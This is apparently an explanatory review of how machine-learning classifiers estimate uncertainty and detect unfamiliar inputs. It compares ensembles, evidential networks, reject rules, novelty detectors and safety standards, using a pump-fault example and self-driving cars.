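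Senge and colleagues illustrate the cause with a drawing of two groups of points and a new point to classify. Every straight line that separates the groups puts the new point on the same side. If curved boundaries are also allowed, some of them put it on the other side, so epistemic uncertainty appears even though the data are the same. The more restrictive the assumptions, the smaller the measured ignorance, and Senge and colleagues take the assumptions for granted rather than test them. Defenders of the first view can reply that neural networks form a far richer family than straight lines, so their predictions can differ much more. Whether they do differ on unfamiliar inputs is partly an empirical question.

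### Getting several answers from a neural network

A modern network has millions of adjustable weights, and nobody can compute the exact Bayesian average over all their settings. Researchers use approximations instead.

A deep ensemble is the simplest way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Engineers train the same network several times, say five, starting each run from different random weights and showing the examples in a different order. In service, every member classifies the input, and the system averages their probabilities and computes the mutual information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the approach easy to implement, with little to tune. Five members need five times the computation, both in training and for every camera frame, though extra hardware can run them in parallel.

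Dropout sampling needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally disable dropout after training, but if they leave it on and pass the same input through the network 20 or 30 times, each pass uses a different random part of the network, and the passes serve as the members. This saves training time, but all the members share one set of weights. The Laplace approximation also starts from a single trained network, but it places a bell curve around the trained weights and draws the members from that curve.

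Evidential networks need only one pass, which is attractive in a vehicle with limited computing power. The network outputs one positive number per class instead of a probability, and each number acts like a count of imaginary past cases. Together these pseudo-counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over the possible class probabilities. In the pump's overlap, outputs of 6 and 6 would mean "50%, give or take 14 percentage points", and outputs of 600 and 600 would mean "50%, give or take 1.4 points". These margins match the standard errors for 12 and 1,200 recorded pumps. For a cracked impeller, the ideal output would be 1 and 1, which makes every probability from 0 to 100% equally plausible.

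Credal methods replace the weighted average with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that all remain possible, with no weights for how likely each one is. The coin known to be fair gets the single value 50%, and the unknown coin gets the whole range from 0 to 100%, which restores the distinction that averaging lost. One way to build a credal set is to use the range of an ensemble's outputs. If two members output 99% and 1% for "pedestrian", the range is 1% to 99%, and a car designed to be cautious could brake based on the upper end. But if both output 99%, the range has zero width.

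### How well the scores find unfamiliar inputs

For years, researchers tested these methods on different tasks, which made their claims hard to compare. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) largely set the pattern for later comparisons. The team, at Google Research, knew of no earlier rigorous large-scale comparison under dataset shift, where inputs in service differ from the training data. They ran existing methods on the same classification problems and measured how the shift affected accuracy and calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies.

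In a much broader comparison, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested 23 uncertainty methods in *probly*, a software package for such methods. The larger experiment used ResNet50, a standard image network, trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. They mixed ImageNet test pictures with unfamiliar ones and used each method to score every picture for epistemic uncertainty. The "far" unfamiliar pictures showed surface textures and wild plants and animals. The "near" ones came from classes outside the thousand that were harder to distinguish from them. A smaller experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes.

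The results below are AUROC values, each averaged over three runs. AUROC is the chance that a method scores a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
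| Dropout sampling | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper (built on an ensemble) | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Evidential network | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network (evidential) | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |

These results give the first view some support. Ensembles and the credal methods built on them beat a single network in all four columns, and no method needed examples of the unfamiliar pictures. But the gains are modest. On far ImageNet pictures, the credal wrapper still ranks about one pair in six incorrectly, compared with two in nine for the single network. On near pictures, the plain ensemble improves on the single network by less than one percentage point.

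Temperature scaling only rescales the scores of one network and, as Hofman, Damke and colleagues say of calibration methods in general, can capture only aleatoric uncertainty. Yet in the table it does slightly better than the deep ensemble on near ImageNet pictures. Part of a method's score on these tests evidently comes from ordinary doubt about the label, which also tends to be higher on strange pictures, so a good AUROC doesn't prove that the method has measured ignorance. The comparison may also be unfair to the ensemble, because the ImageNet networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet. If the members shared that starting point, they may have been more alike than independently trained networks would be.

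Another of their experiments tests epistemic uncertainty on a task it should suit, choosing which new examples to label, since a model should learn most from the examples it is most ignorant about. On one table of synthetic data, a deep ensemble averaged 78.3% accuracy over the experiment when it chose by epistemic uncertainty and 85.7% when it chose by total uncertainty. An ordinary network that picked its examples at random averaged 87.5%. Hofman, Damke and colleagues suggest that the problem may be poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than the principle of selecting by it. That is fair, but engineers have to work with the estimates currently available.

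They also checked credal sets against images that several people had labelled. The vote shares approximate the true label probabilities, which a credal set should contain. On microscope pictures of mouse bone, the sets from three ensemble methods contained the observed shares less than 5% of the time. On pictures for judging the quality of MRI scans, one method reached 83%, but with much wider sets, while the other two stayed below 30%. With about 15 votes per bone image, the observed shares are rough estimates, so even an accurate narrow set would often miss them. Still, the sets look too narrow, even on familiar inputs.

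### Which formula, and which unfamiliar inputs?

Mutual information is one of several ways to measure disagreement between members. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) derives a family of measures by defining epistemic uncertainty as how much a forecaster could expect to reduce their loss by learning the true probabilities before predicting. Each loss function gives a different measure. Logarithmic loss gives mutual information, squared error gives the spread of the members' probabilities around their average, and counting wrong labels gives a measure that is above zero only when members prefer different labels.

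The choice of measure matters when members agree on the label but not on its probability. If one of two members gives "worn bearing" 99% and the other gives it 60%, the label-counting measure is zero, while mutual information is 0.143 nats. That difference in probability may be the only sign that an input is unfamiliar.

The experiment used networks trained on CIFAR-10 and took unfamiliar inputs from three other collections: objects from a hundred other classes, photographs of places, and house numbers. With a five-member ensemble, mutual information detected these inputs with AUROCs of 0.860, 0.856 and 0.872, compared with 0.762, 0.758 and 0.776 for the label-counting measure. Mutual information also beat the label-counting measure with dropout and Laplace, scoring between 0.829 and 0.865. The paper is subtitled *One Size Does Not Fit All* because the best measure depended on the task. The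 label-counting measure did best for choosing new examples to label, and total uncertainty did best for rejecting likely errors on familiar inputs.

The choice of unfamiliar inputs affected the results even more than the choice of formula. For an ImageNet network with the Laplace approximation, mutual information separated house numbers from familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.994. On ImageNet-O, a collection of pictures chosen because they fool such networks, the AUROC was 0.789. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier warn that AUROC depends on both the quality of the measure and the kind of unfamiliarity in the test, and they caution against treating the success of mutual information as universal.

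### Dangerous doubt and harmless doubt

A single figure also conceals which classes are in doubt. A car that cannot decide between a lamppost and a tree can usually drive on, but one that cannot decide between a lamppost and a pedestrian should slow down. The mutual information may be the same in both cases. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, split it into one contribution per class:

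C_k = σ_k² / (2μ_k)

Here μ_k is the average probability that the members give to class k, and σ_k² is the variance of those probabilities. The formula comes from a quadratic approximation of the entropy around the average prediction. The second derivative of entropy has no terms that mix two classes, so the approximation splits into one term per class, and these terms add up to roughly the mutual information.

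Two ensemble members might both give "pedestrian" 2%, while one gives "lamppost" 68% and "tree" 30% and the other reverses these two figures. If variance is the mean squared deviation, the pedestrian contributes 0 to the sum of the class variances, and the lamppost and the tree contribute 0.036 each. If the pedestrian and the tree switch roles, the sum stays the same, but the pedestrian now contributes 0.036 and the car has a reason to brake.

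Dividing by μ_k matters for rare classes, which are often the dangerous ones. If the average probability of a class is 1%, its variance cannot exceed about 0.01, however much the members disagree. Variance alone would therefore hide the uncertainty when most members give "pedestrian" a very low probability but a few do not. The division removes this limit, but it also makes the approximation least reliable for these classes. Toure and Stephens add a check that flags the unreliable cases.

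Their main test is medical, but there too one kind of error is much worse than the other. They pooled 39,970 photographs of the retina, graded for damage from diabetes, and had a Bayesian network refer its most uncertain cases to a doctor. The worse error was to keep a serious case and grade it as safe. Averaged over all referral rates, deferring cases by the largest contribution from a serious grade lowered this error by 34.7% compared with deferring by mutual information. At the practical setting where the network kept 80% of cases, the improvement was smaller: the share of kept serious cases graded as safe fell from 33.9% to 30.2%.

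The advantage also depended on how the members were made. With dropout sampling, the same per-class rule barely improved on mutual information, and the best results came from a rule that detects members shifting probability between a safe and a serious grade. Toure and Stephens conclude that the approximation to the Bayesian average matters at least as much as the formula applied to it. They also deliberately mislabelled part of the training data, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty and leave epistemic uncertainty nearly unchanged. This happened when they trained the whole network as a Bayesian network. When they attached a Bayesian last layer to a frozen, ready-made network, epistemic uncertainty rose by between 0.7% and 2% for each 1% rise in aleatoric uncertainty. Many engineering teams start from ready-made networks because they need less training data, so their estimates of epistemic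 uncertainty are likely to rise with label noise in the same way.

The per-class contributions helped only a little in detecting unfamiliar inputs. When a network trained on pictures of clothing was tested on handwritten Japanese characters, the sum of the contributions reached an AUROC of 0.735, against 0.724 for mutual information. Even with the sum, a Japanese character often scored no higher than a piece of clothing. When the familiar data were intensive-care records and the unfamiliar data were from newborns, the figures were 0.815 and 0.802. Restricting the score to the critical class, death, lowered the 0.815 to 0.740, because most of the change was in the other class. An engineer who watches only the dangerous classes can therefore miss a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

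### The dispute over evidential networks

Evidential networks promise the most for the least computation, and they have drawn the sharpest criticism. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) argue that the spread of the Dirichlet distribution should match how much the estimated probabilities would vary if the network were retrained on fresh data. They find, in theory and in experiments, that evidential networks do not achieve this.

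The problem starts with the training objective, which is commonly to minimise the average loss over many possible class probabilities drawn from the network's distribution. An average can never be lower than its smallest member, so the network does best by putting all its weight on the single value with the lowest loss. This amounts to complete certainty, whether the waterworks recorded twelve pumps or 1,200. To prevent this, developers add a penalty for too little spread. The spread then depends on how strong they make the penalty as well as on how much the network has learned from the data. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) makes the complementary criticism that the reported epistemic uncertainty does not vanish even with infinite data.

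Proponents have answered in two ways, the first of which is to make a weaker claim. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to clicks on ranked results, accepts the theoretical criticism but defends evidential learning as a useful heuristic. It argues that the penalty and stopping training early keep the distribution from collapsing, and that the remaining spread is a reasonable proxy for epistemic uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues themselves observe that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only relative scores, so the scores can be useful even if their absolute values are wrong.

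This defence would be enough if the ranking were good, but in the comparison by Hofman, Damke and colleagues, both evidential methods ranked unfamiliar ImageNet pictures less well than a single ordinary network did. Shen and colleagues accept that evidential methods sometimes work well in practice, but argue that they do so despite estimating uncertainty poorly. They find that adding uncertainty about the model itself helps, though this requires some of the computation that evidential networks were meant to avoid.

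The other answer is to repair the method. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) replaces the improvised penalty with an objective derived from Bayesian inference, and reports better results than earlier evidential methods. In *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) agree with the critics that the standard form mixes the two kinds of uncertainty and is overconfident on OOD inputs. They train one component to predict the label and another to estimate how densely the training data cover the region around the input. Where coverage is thin, the pseudo-counts shrink and the prediction moves towards equal probabilities for all classes. This would be the right behaviour for the cracked impeller, provided the density estimate is sound. The posterior network in the table also bases its pseudo-counts on a density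 estimate, but it did little better than guessing on far ImageNet pictures.

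## Second view: a separate detector should recognise unfamiliar inputs

Some evidential networks use a built-in density estimate to measure how unfamiliar an input is. Supporters of the second view would move this check to a separate novelty detector, which scores the input regardless of the label the classifier gives it.

They argue that softmax probabilities only compare the known classes with one another, because the probabilities add up to 1. For the cracked impeller, "worn bearing" is arguably the better of the two labels, since a pump that shakes at 12 mm/s is more like a worn pump than a healthy one. The classifier has correctly picked the known class that fits best, but its 99.997% confidence doesn't show whether any known class fits.

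In *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2021) teaches refusing doubtful inputs as a technique for a closed world, and anomaly detection (also called novelty detection) as the technique for an open world.

### Refusing doubtful inputs

The classic treatment of refusal is Chow (1970), *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. Let P(k | x) be the true probability of class k given the input x. A classifier that answers with the likeliest class is wrong with probability 1 − max P(k | x). If an error costs 1 and a refusal costs c, refusing is cheaper whenever that probability exceeds c, which gives the rule

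refuse if max P(k | x) < T, where T = 1 − c

No other rule rejects fewer inputs for a given error rate. If a wrong label costs the waterworks ten times as much as a manual inspection, then c is 0.1 and T is 90%. A reading in the overlap goes to a technician because the classifier's confidence is only 50%, but the cracked impeller is not sent for inspection because the confidence is 99.997%.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is optimal only if the estimated probabilities are correct, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. That would not help with the pump, because a threshold high enough to refuse the cracked impeller would also refuse a typical worn bearing, which has a probability of 98.7%. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) explains that this kind of refusal is different from novelty detection, because it still assumes that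 every input belongs to a known class and only guards against confusing one known class with another.

### Penalising labels far from the data

Open-set recognition drops that assumption and requires the classifier to reject inputs from classes it has never seen. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its first formal definition. They call the space far from all training examples "open space" and define a risk for labelling it:

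R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier recognises a given class and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space it assigns to that class, and S is a large ball containing both O and the training examples. The ratio is the share of the region assigned to the class that lies far from any training example. Training minimises this ratio plus a weighted measure of error on the training examples. Unlike the usual risk, the ratio also counts regions that never produce examples, in proportion to their volume.

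A straight-line classifier does very badly by this measure. The pump classifier labels everything on one side of a line "worn bearing". If all the recorded readings fit inside a circle of radius 1 and S is a circle of radius 10, about 99% of the region labelled "worn bearing" is open space. With more sensors, the share is even closer to 100%.

As a remedy, Scheirer and colleagues propose the 1-vs-set machine, which adds a second boundary parallel to the first. The waterworks might accept "worn bearing" only for scores between 0 and 8, which would exclude the cracked impeller, at 10.3. But the strip between the two boundaries is infinitely long. A seized pump with no vibration and a bearing at 162 °C scores 4, so the classifier would still label it a worn bearing, with 98% confidence. In their simplest model, Scheirer and colleagues treat the strip's risk as zero because its share of the ball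 approaches zero as the ball grows. By the ratio above, roughly 90% of a thin strip in the two-circle example would still be open space. They also add penalties for open space closer to the data and say that their ratio is only one possible definition. Any such definition has to use volume or something like it instead of probability, because nobody knows how often or where unknown classes occur.

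### Scores for unfamiliarity

Most detectors for neural networks work on an already trained network without retraining it. They use either its class scores f_k (also called logits) or its features z (the outputs of the layer before the class scores). They need only one pass through the network, whereas an ensemble needs several.

The table applies the common scores to three pump readings, using the two sensor values as features. A higher value means a less familiar input. The calculations assume that the two classes are equally common and that each has standard deviations of 1 mm/s and 8 °C. The pump's score s becomes a pair of class scores, s/2 for "worn bearing" and −s/2 for "healthy". The density formula follows Dietterich's *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), and the others follow Ray's *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026).

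| Score | Formula | Typical worn bearing | Overlap | Cracked impeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 1 − max p_k | 0.013 | 0.5 | 0.00003 |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(f_k) | −2.16 | −0.69 | −5.15 |
| Mahalanobis distance | min over k of (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k) | 0 | 6.25 | 50.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance from z to its k-th nearest training example | Small | Small | Large |
| Density | −log P(z) | 4.6 | 7.1 | 29.6 |

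Maximum softmax and energy depend only on the classifier's output, and both rank the cracked impeller as the most familiar of the three readings. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that a threshold on softmax probability improves open-set recognition somewhat but does not solve the problem of fooling images, which the classifier labels confidently even though they show none of the known objects.

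The other scores compare the input's position with the training data. In the Mahalanobis formula, μ_k is the average of class k and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how features vary together. With two uncorrelated sensors, the distance from the cracked impeller to the average worn bearing is (12 − 6)²/1² + (45 − 75)²/8² = 50.1. If the clusters are normally distributed, at most about 1% of familiar readings exceed 9.2. As the second view recommends, a threshold of 9.2 stops the cracked impeller and lets the overlap reading through to the classifier, where Chow's rule sends it to a technician.

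The scores rank differently on photographs. Ray trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and tested them on house numbers, pictures from fifty unrelated classes, and random noise. The average AUROC was 0.867 for maximum softmax, 0.880 for energy and 0.897 for nearest neighbours, but only 0.679 for Mahalanobis distance, which worked so well on the pump. A five-member ensemble reached 0.883. The comparison favours the ensemble, which labelled 95% of familiar pictures correctly, compared with 87% for the single network behind the detectors.

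### Training with sample outliers

Engineers can also show the network some unfamiliar inputs during training. Outlier Exposure, as Dietterich and Guyer (2022) describe it in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, uses unlabelled pictures from other classes and trains the network to spread its probabilities over all the known ones. One way to write the objective is

average loss on familiar examples − λ · average entropy on outliers

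where λ sets how much the outliers count. The waterworks could record pumps with blocked inlets or air in the pipes and train the classifier to answer 50% for all of them. It could also give them a class of their own, called "other". In the vocabulary of Geng and colleagues, these faults then become known unknown classes. Whether the network also becomes less confident about a cracked impeller depends on how much a cracked impeller resembles the recorded faults. Scheirer and colleagues quote an earlier paper's adaptation of Tolstoy: "each negative example is negative in its own way."

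Hein and colleagues used this kind of training when they penalised confidence on noise, and the penalty worked far better for handwritten digits than for a hundred kinds of object. Ray's detector, which combines Mahalanobis distance with other signals, reached an average AUROC of 0.948. However, it had trained on 5,000 house numbers, and its test included other house numbers. Ray calls these training examples crucial, but the paper's experiment shows no clear benefit from them. The default version, trained on house numbers, scored 0.916 on new ones, while a variant trained only on noise scored 0.922. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the default version varied by about 0.009 in average AUROC.

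### The GE method

In *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020) present a detector they developed at General Electric's research laboratory for uses including industrial control. They treat a classifier's label as a belief and start from the philosophical idea that a belief counts as knowledge only if it is justified. High test accuracy justifies trusting the classifier on average but not trusting any particular label, so their method searches the training examples for evidence about each input.

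1. The network labels the input.
2. In each of one to three chosen layers, the method finds every training example whose activations lie within a distance ε of the input's activations.
3. It collects the labels of these neighbours. If any chosen layer contains no neighbours, the collection is empty.
4. It reports "I know" if the network's label is the only one in the collection, "I may know" if other labels are there too, and "I don't know" if the network's label is missing.

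For the pump, distances are measured in standard deviations and ε is set to 1. A typical worn bearing gives "I know", and a reading in the overlap gives "I may know". The cracked impeller is about seven units from the average worn bearing and has no neighbours, so it gives "I don't know". A method that always looked up the five nearest examples would miss the lack of neighbours, because every input has five nearest examples, however distant they are.

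The result depends on ε. If ε is close to zero, the method never finds any evidence, and if it is huge, every input has neighbours from every class. Virani and colleagues choose the value that gives the most "I know" answers on held-out familiar data. This is practical, but it adjusts ε to the spacing of the known classes, and the data don't show how far an unknown fault will be from those classes.

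They compared the method with a simple threshold on softmax confidence, set to accept a similar share of undisturbed inputs. Each cell in the table gives the share of inputs a method accepted and, in brackets, how many of those the network labelled correctly.

| Test data | Confidence threshold | Neighbours within ε |
|---|---|---|
| Power-grid stability, undisturbed | 66.1% (99.5%) | 61.5% (99.2%) |
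| Power-grid stability, large noise | 93.3% (43.3%) | 0.1% (75.0%) |
| German traffic signs, undisturbed | 46.6% (100%) | 48.8% (99.9%) |
| German traffic signs, adversarial changes | 63.1% (6.4%) | 14.0% (1.5%) |

When the noise was large, the confidence threshold accepted more of the grid data than before, even though the network misclassified more than half of it. The neighbour method accepted almost none of the data. For the traffic signs, Virani and colleagues altered the pictures to mislead the network, and the neighbour method cut the number of wrongly accepted signs by more than three quarters.

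Moderate noise was harder to detect. When the grid data was disturbed less, the neighbour method returned "I know" for 33% of inputs, and about a quarter of those labels were wrong. The method is also very cautious on ordinary inputs. The traffic-sign network classified about 97% of undisturbed signs correctly, but the method accepted fewer than half of them, and it would hardly be practical for a car to slow down for all the others.

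The tests used public data sets and disturbed familiar inputs instead of adding new classes, so they don't show how often the method would catch a fault like the cracked impeller. Virani and colleagues name several practical limits, including the memory and computation needed to store and search the training set. They consider the most crucial limit to be that mathematical distance, especially in the early layers, may not match similarity in meaning. Distance in the later layers matches it better for known classes, because training brings examples of the same class together there, but this also causes a problem for unknown classes.

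### Features that leave out the novelty

Suppose that the waterworks adds a microphone, and that healthy and worn pumps sound the same. Sound does not help a network distinguish them, so the features it learns may omit sound. A loose coupling that changes only the sound would then produce the same features as a healthy pump. The microphone would record the difference, but no score computed from those features could detect it. More generally, Dietterich states that a deep network learns only the features it needs for its training task, and these may not separate new inputs from familiar ones.

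Dietterich and Guyer trained an image network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. Training moved pictures of the six known classes away from the centre of the feature space into six clusters. Most pictures of the four novel classes stayed near the centre, but others landed inside the known clusters. A picture from a known class activated about ten features above a given level, while one from a novel class activated about six.

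This and similar results led to the Familiarity Hypothesis, which is that detectors based on class scores succeed mainly because familiar features are absent from a new picture, and hardly at all because the network detects new features in it. The test used a network trained on eight kinds of object. Blurring the object in each picture showed which of the network's features depended on it. In the unfamiliar picture that the network scored as most novel, the largest class score was about 7.5 below its usual level, and missing object features accounted for 6.2 of that drop.

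If the hypothesis is correct, the largest class score (the maximum logit) should detect unfamiliar inputs better than Mahalanobis distance, because it counts only the features relevant to each class. The maximum logit did achieve higher AUROCs than Mahalanobis distance.

| Training classes and novel classes | Maximum logit | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 and 4 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
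| CIFAR-100, 10 and 10 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 and 1,000 (easy) | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 and 1,000 (hard) | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

The pump gave the opposite result because of where the unfamiliar inputs lie. The cracked impeller's readings are far outside the recorded range, where class scores grow without limit, as in Hein and colleagues' theorem. The novel photographs lie near the centre of the feature space, where class scores are small. Dietterich and Guyer note that outlier detection works well on tables of measurements but has worked poorly on learned features. An engineer who picks one score is therefore guessing what unfamiliar inputs will look like. Using both scores and raising an alarm on either would reduce this risk but cause more false alarms.

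A detector that looks for missing familiar features can flag a partly hidden familiar object as new, because that object lacks them too. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUROC for separating them from novel ones fell from 0.671 to 0.540. They also expect a detector to miss a new object that shares a picture with a familiar one, because the familiar object produces a high class score by itself. Pictures from a car's camera usually contain many objects. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately, but the locating step must then detect objects for which it has no class.

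New classes that closely resemble known ones are especially hard. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap": a network tends to confuse such classes with familiar ones, and with high confidence. The tests in the table are also mild compared with service. Scheirer and colleagues measure how open a problem is by

openness = 1 − √(2 · training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

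where target classes are the ones the system must identify. With six training classes, six targets and ten classes in the test, openness is 13%. They expect it to approach 100% in almost any unconstrained problem in the real world.

### Why density models fail on images

A detector that flags inputs with low estimated probability density can miss unfamiliar images. In practice, density models built from deep networks can give these images a higher density than images like those in the training set. This can happen even though density models learn what the data look like without labels, which seems to avoid the trouble with features.

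One explanation is that an input can have high density without being typical. In a normal distribution with a thousand dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 32 units away from it. If this explains the failures, even a perfect density model would have them, and engineers should test whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high.

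Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject this explanation for the failures on images and attribute them to errors in the estimated densities. If they are right, better density models could help. The three also prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without an assumption about which unfamiliar inputs matter, so even a better model would need one.

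### Learning features from more data

A network that drops whatever its task doesn't require may keep more if its task is broader. Dietterich recommends foundation models, which are large networks trained on as much varied data as developers can find, including pictures altered with rotations and simulated snow and rain. Such a network should learn features for most of the visible world. His example is the Onewheel, an electric board with a single wheel. It would still be new to a car's classifier, but the network should have the features to represent it as distinct from all the known objects. He credits these models with major improvements in anomaly detection, but adds that no method is guaranteed to detect every novelty.

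Dietterich and Guyer tested the idea in a small experiment, with ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as novel. They compared a network trained only on the known classes with one also trained on the remaining eighty. The extra classes raised the AUROC of the maximum logit from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the detector did not use their scores, so broader training clearly improved the features. But the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose only from 0.540 to 0.588, and the novel images still activated fewer features than the familiar ones. Even with nine times as many training classes, the detector was still responding mostly to the absence of familiar features.

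The extra classes came from the same collection as the novel ones, so they probably resembled the novel classes more than a real surprise would resemble anything in a training set. Tests of foundation models have a similar problem, because a network trained on most of the pictures developers could find may already have been trained on the objects a test treats as new. If so, a high score on those objects is weak evidence of how the network would handle an object nobody has photographed. The approach is also difficult to apply to pumps, because it needs recordings from many machines with many different faults, and operators replace most worn parts before they fail in unusual ways.

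## Third view: find the unknowns before and during service

At best, a novelty detector shows the crew at the waterworks that a reading looks strange, but not that the impeller has cracked or what to do about it. If someone on the team had thought of cracked impellers a year earlier, or seen one at another site, the engineers could have recorded the fault, given it its own label and told crews how to respond. Supporters of the third view therefore want engineers to search for unfamiliar inputs, first in tests and simulators and later in the field, and to turn each one they find into an ordinary engineering problem.

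Gansch and Adee prefer field observation to uncertainty-aware software because developers can build in only the knowledge they already have. Yet they expect some unforeseen scenarios to remain however long developers search, and they want the car to tolerate them. This is in tension with their low opinion of uncertainty-aware software, which is meant to provide that tolerance.

### The road-vehicle standard

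The older standard ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. But a car can also crash while every part works as designed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such hazards. It defines safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits in performance. If the Uber car in Tempe failed to recognise the pedestrian because its software wasn't designed to account for jaywalking, its specification had a gap.

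The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. The examples below do not come from ISO.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian on a crosswalk in daylight | Low sun that blinds the camera, as the developers have noticed |
| Unknown | A carnival float that nobody tested, which the car happens to avoid | A fallen road sign that the car takes for a valid one |

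Development has to shrink the unknown hazardous area. Finding a hazardous scenario only moves it from unknown to known, and engineers must then change something to make it safe. The measures ISO lists include modifying the system, restricting its functions and handing authority over to someone else. For example, a carmaker that knows low sun is hazardous can add a radar, or it can leave the classifier as it is and disable hands-free driving when the sun is low.

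Nobody can check that there are no unknown hazardous scenarios. ISO therefore has developers set acceptance criteria for the residual risk and evaluate the part of it that comes from such scenarios, though it is unclear whether anyone can estimate that part. ISO also extends this work into the operation phase.

"Unknown" is a broader term here than "unknown unknown". It includes untested combinations of familiar conditions, such as a wet road, low sun and a white lorry, even when all three are on the designers' list. Many search methods are good at finding such combinations but much weaker at finding a condition missing from the list.

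### The coverage argument

Salay and Czarnecki propose a way to argue that the remaining unknown unknowns do not matter for safety. Developers would argue that safety-relevant cases are very likely to be either in the data or so similar to labelled examples that their labels follow automatically. If so, errors on other inputs do not affect safety. The argument is attractive because a car's developers would not have to foresee every billboard pattern if billboards do not affect braking.

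To support it, they would first identify the characteristics that vary between inputs, divide each into ranges and collect examples from different combinations of those ranges, with more examples where an error would do more harm. They could then fill the gaps by altering existing examples in ways that should not change the label. Salay and Czarnecki mention adding snow to a scene with a generative adversarial network, which is a network trained to produce realistic pictures.

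The premise is the weak point because it covers all dangerous cases, including those nobody has imagined. Before the impeller cracked, the waterworks could have made the argument in good faith and found nothing in its records to contradict it. Counting combinations does not help, because eight characteristics with five ranges each give 390,625 combinations, and a data set with an example of every one could still lack any variation in a ninth characteristic. Salay and Czarnecki offer the argument as only one possibility and suggest backing it up with novelty detection and an emergency fallback.

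### Paying people to find confident errors

Random checks are a poor way to find rare errors. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost consider a classifier that finds hate speech on web pages so that advertisers can avoid it. Suppose that one page in a thousand contains hate speech and that the classifier labels 95% of each class correctly. Inspectors would have to read about 20,000 randomly chosen pages to find one hateful page that the classifier had labeled benign. Those pages would also include about 1,000 harmless ones that it had flagged.

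The usual shortcut is to inspect the pages on which the classifier is least certain. This finds errors faster, but those errors are known unknowns. Attenberg and colleagues wanted to find errors the classifier made with confidence. In 2011 they described a game in which people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, earned up to 50 cents for each page that fooled the classifier. Trusted judges decided the correct label.

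At first, players had to wait up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the designers added instant feedback from the classifier. Players then found it much easier to submit harmless pages that the classifier flagged than hateful pages that it missed, and some cheated by insisting that correct labels were wrong. The designers split the game into two tasks, one for each type of error. They also tied the reward to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, paying little for low-confidence mistakes and the maximum for high-confidence ones.

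For comparison, inspectors checked pages in the standard way, with equal numbers from each band of confidence.

| Classifier | Errors among pages inspected in the standard way | Errors among pages from players |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |

The kind of error matters more than the count. Inspectors could have raised their counts by reading only low-confidence pages, but every error they found would then have been a known unknown. A quarter of the errors that players found were pages the classifier had called benign with 100% confidence. These errors also seemed to form coherent groups that the classifier missed altogether, which would make them more useful to engineers than a set of unrelated errors.

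Attenberg and colleagues call any confident error an unknown unknown, so a familiar kind of page that the classifier learned badly also counts. Their players also had an easier job than someone testing a machine, because a web page takes no effort to submit and a judge can label it at a glance. The pump classifier is almost as easy to test, because a mechanic could type in 12 mm/s and 45 °C and immediately see the absurd 99.997%. For a car's camera, a tester has to stage or render the scene, and for some faults nobody knows the right label until someone takes the machine apart.

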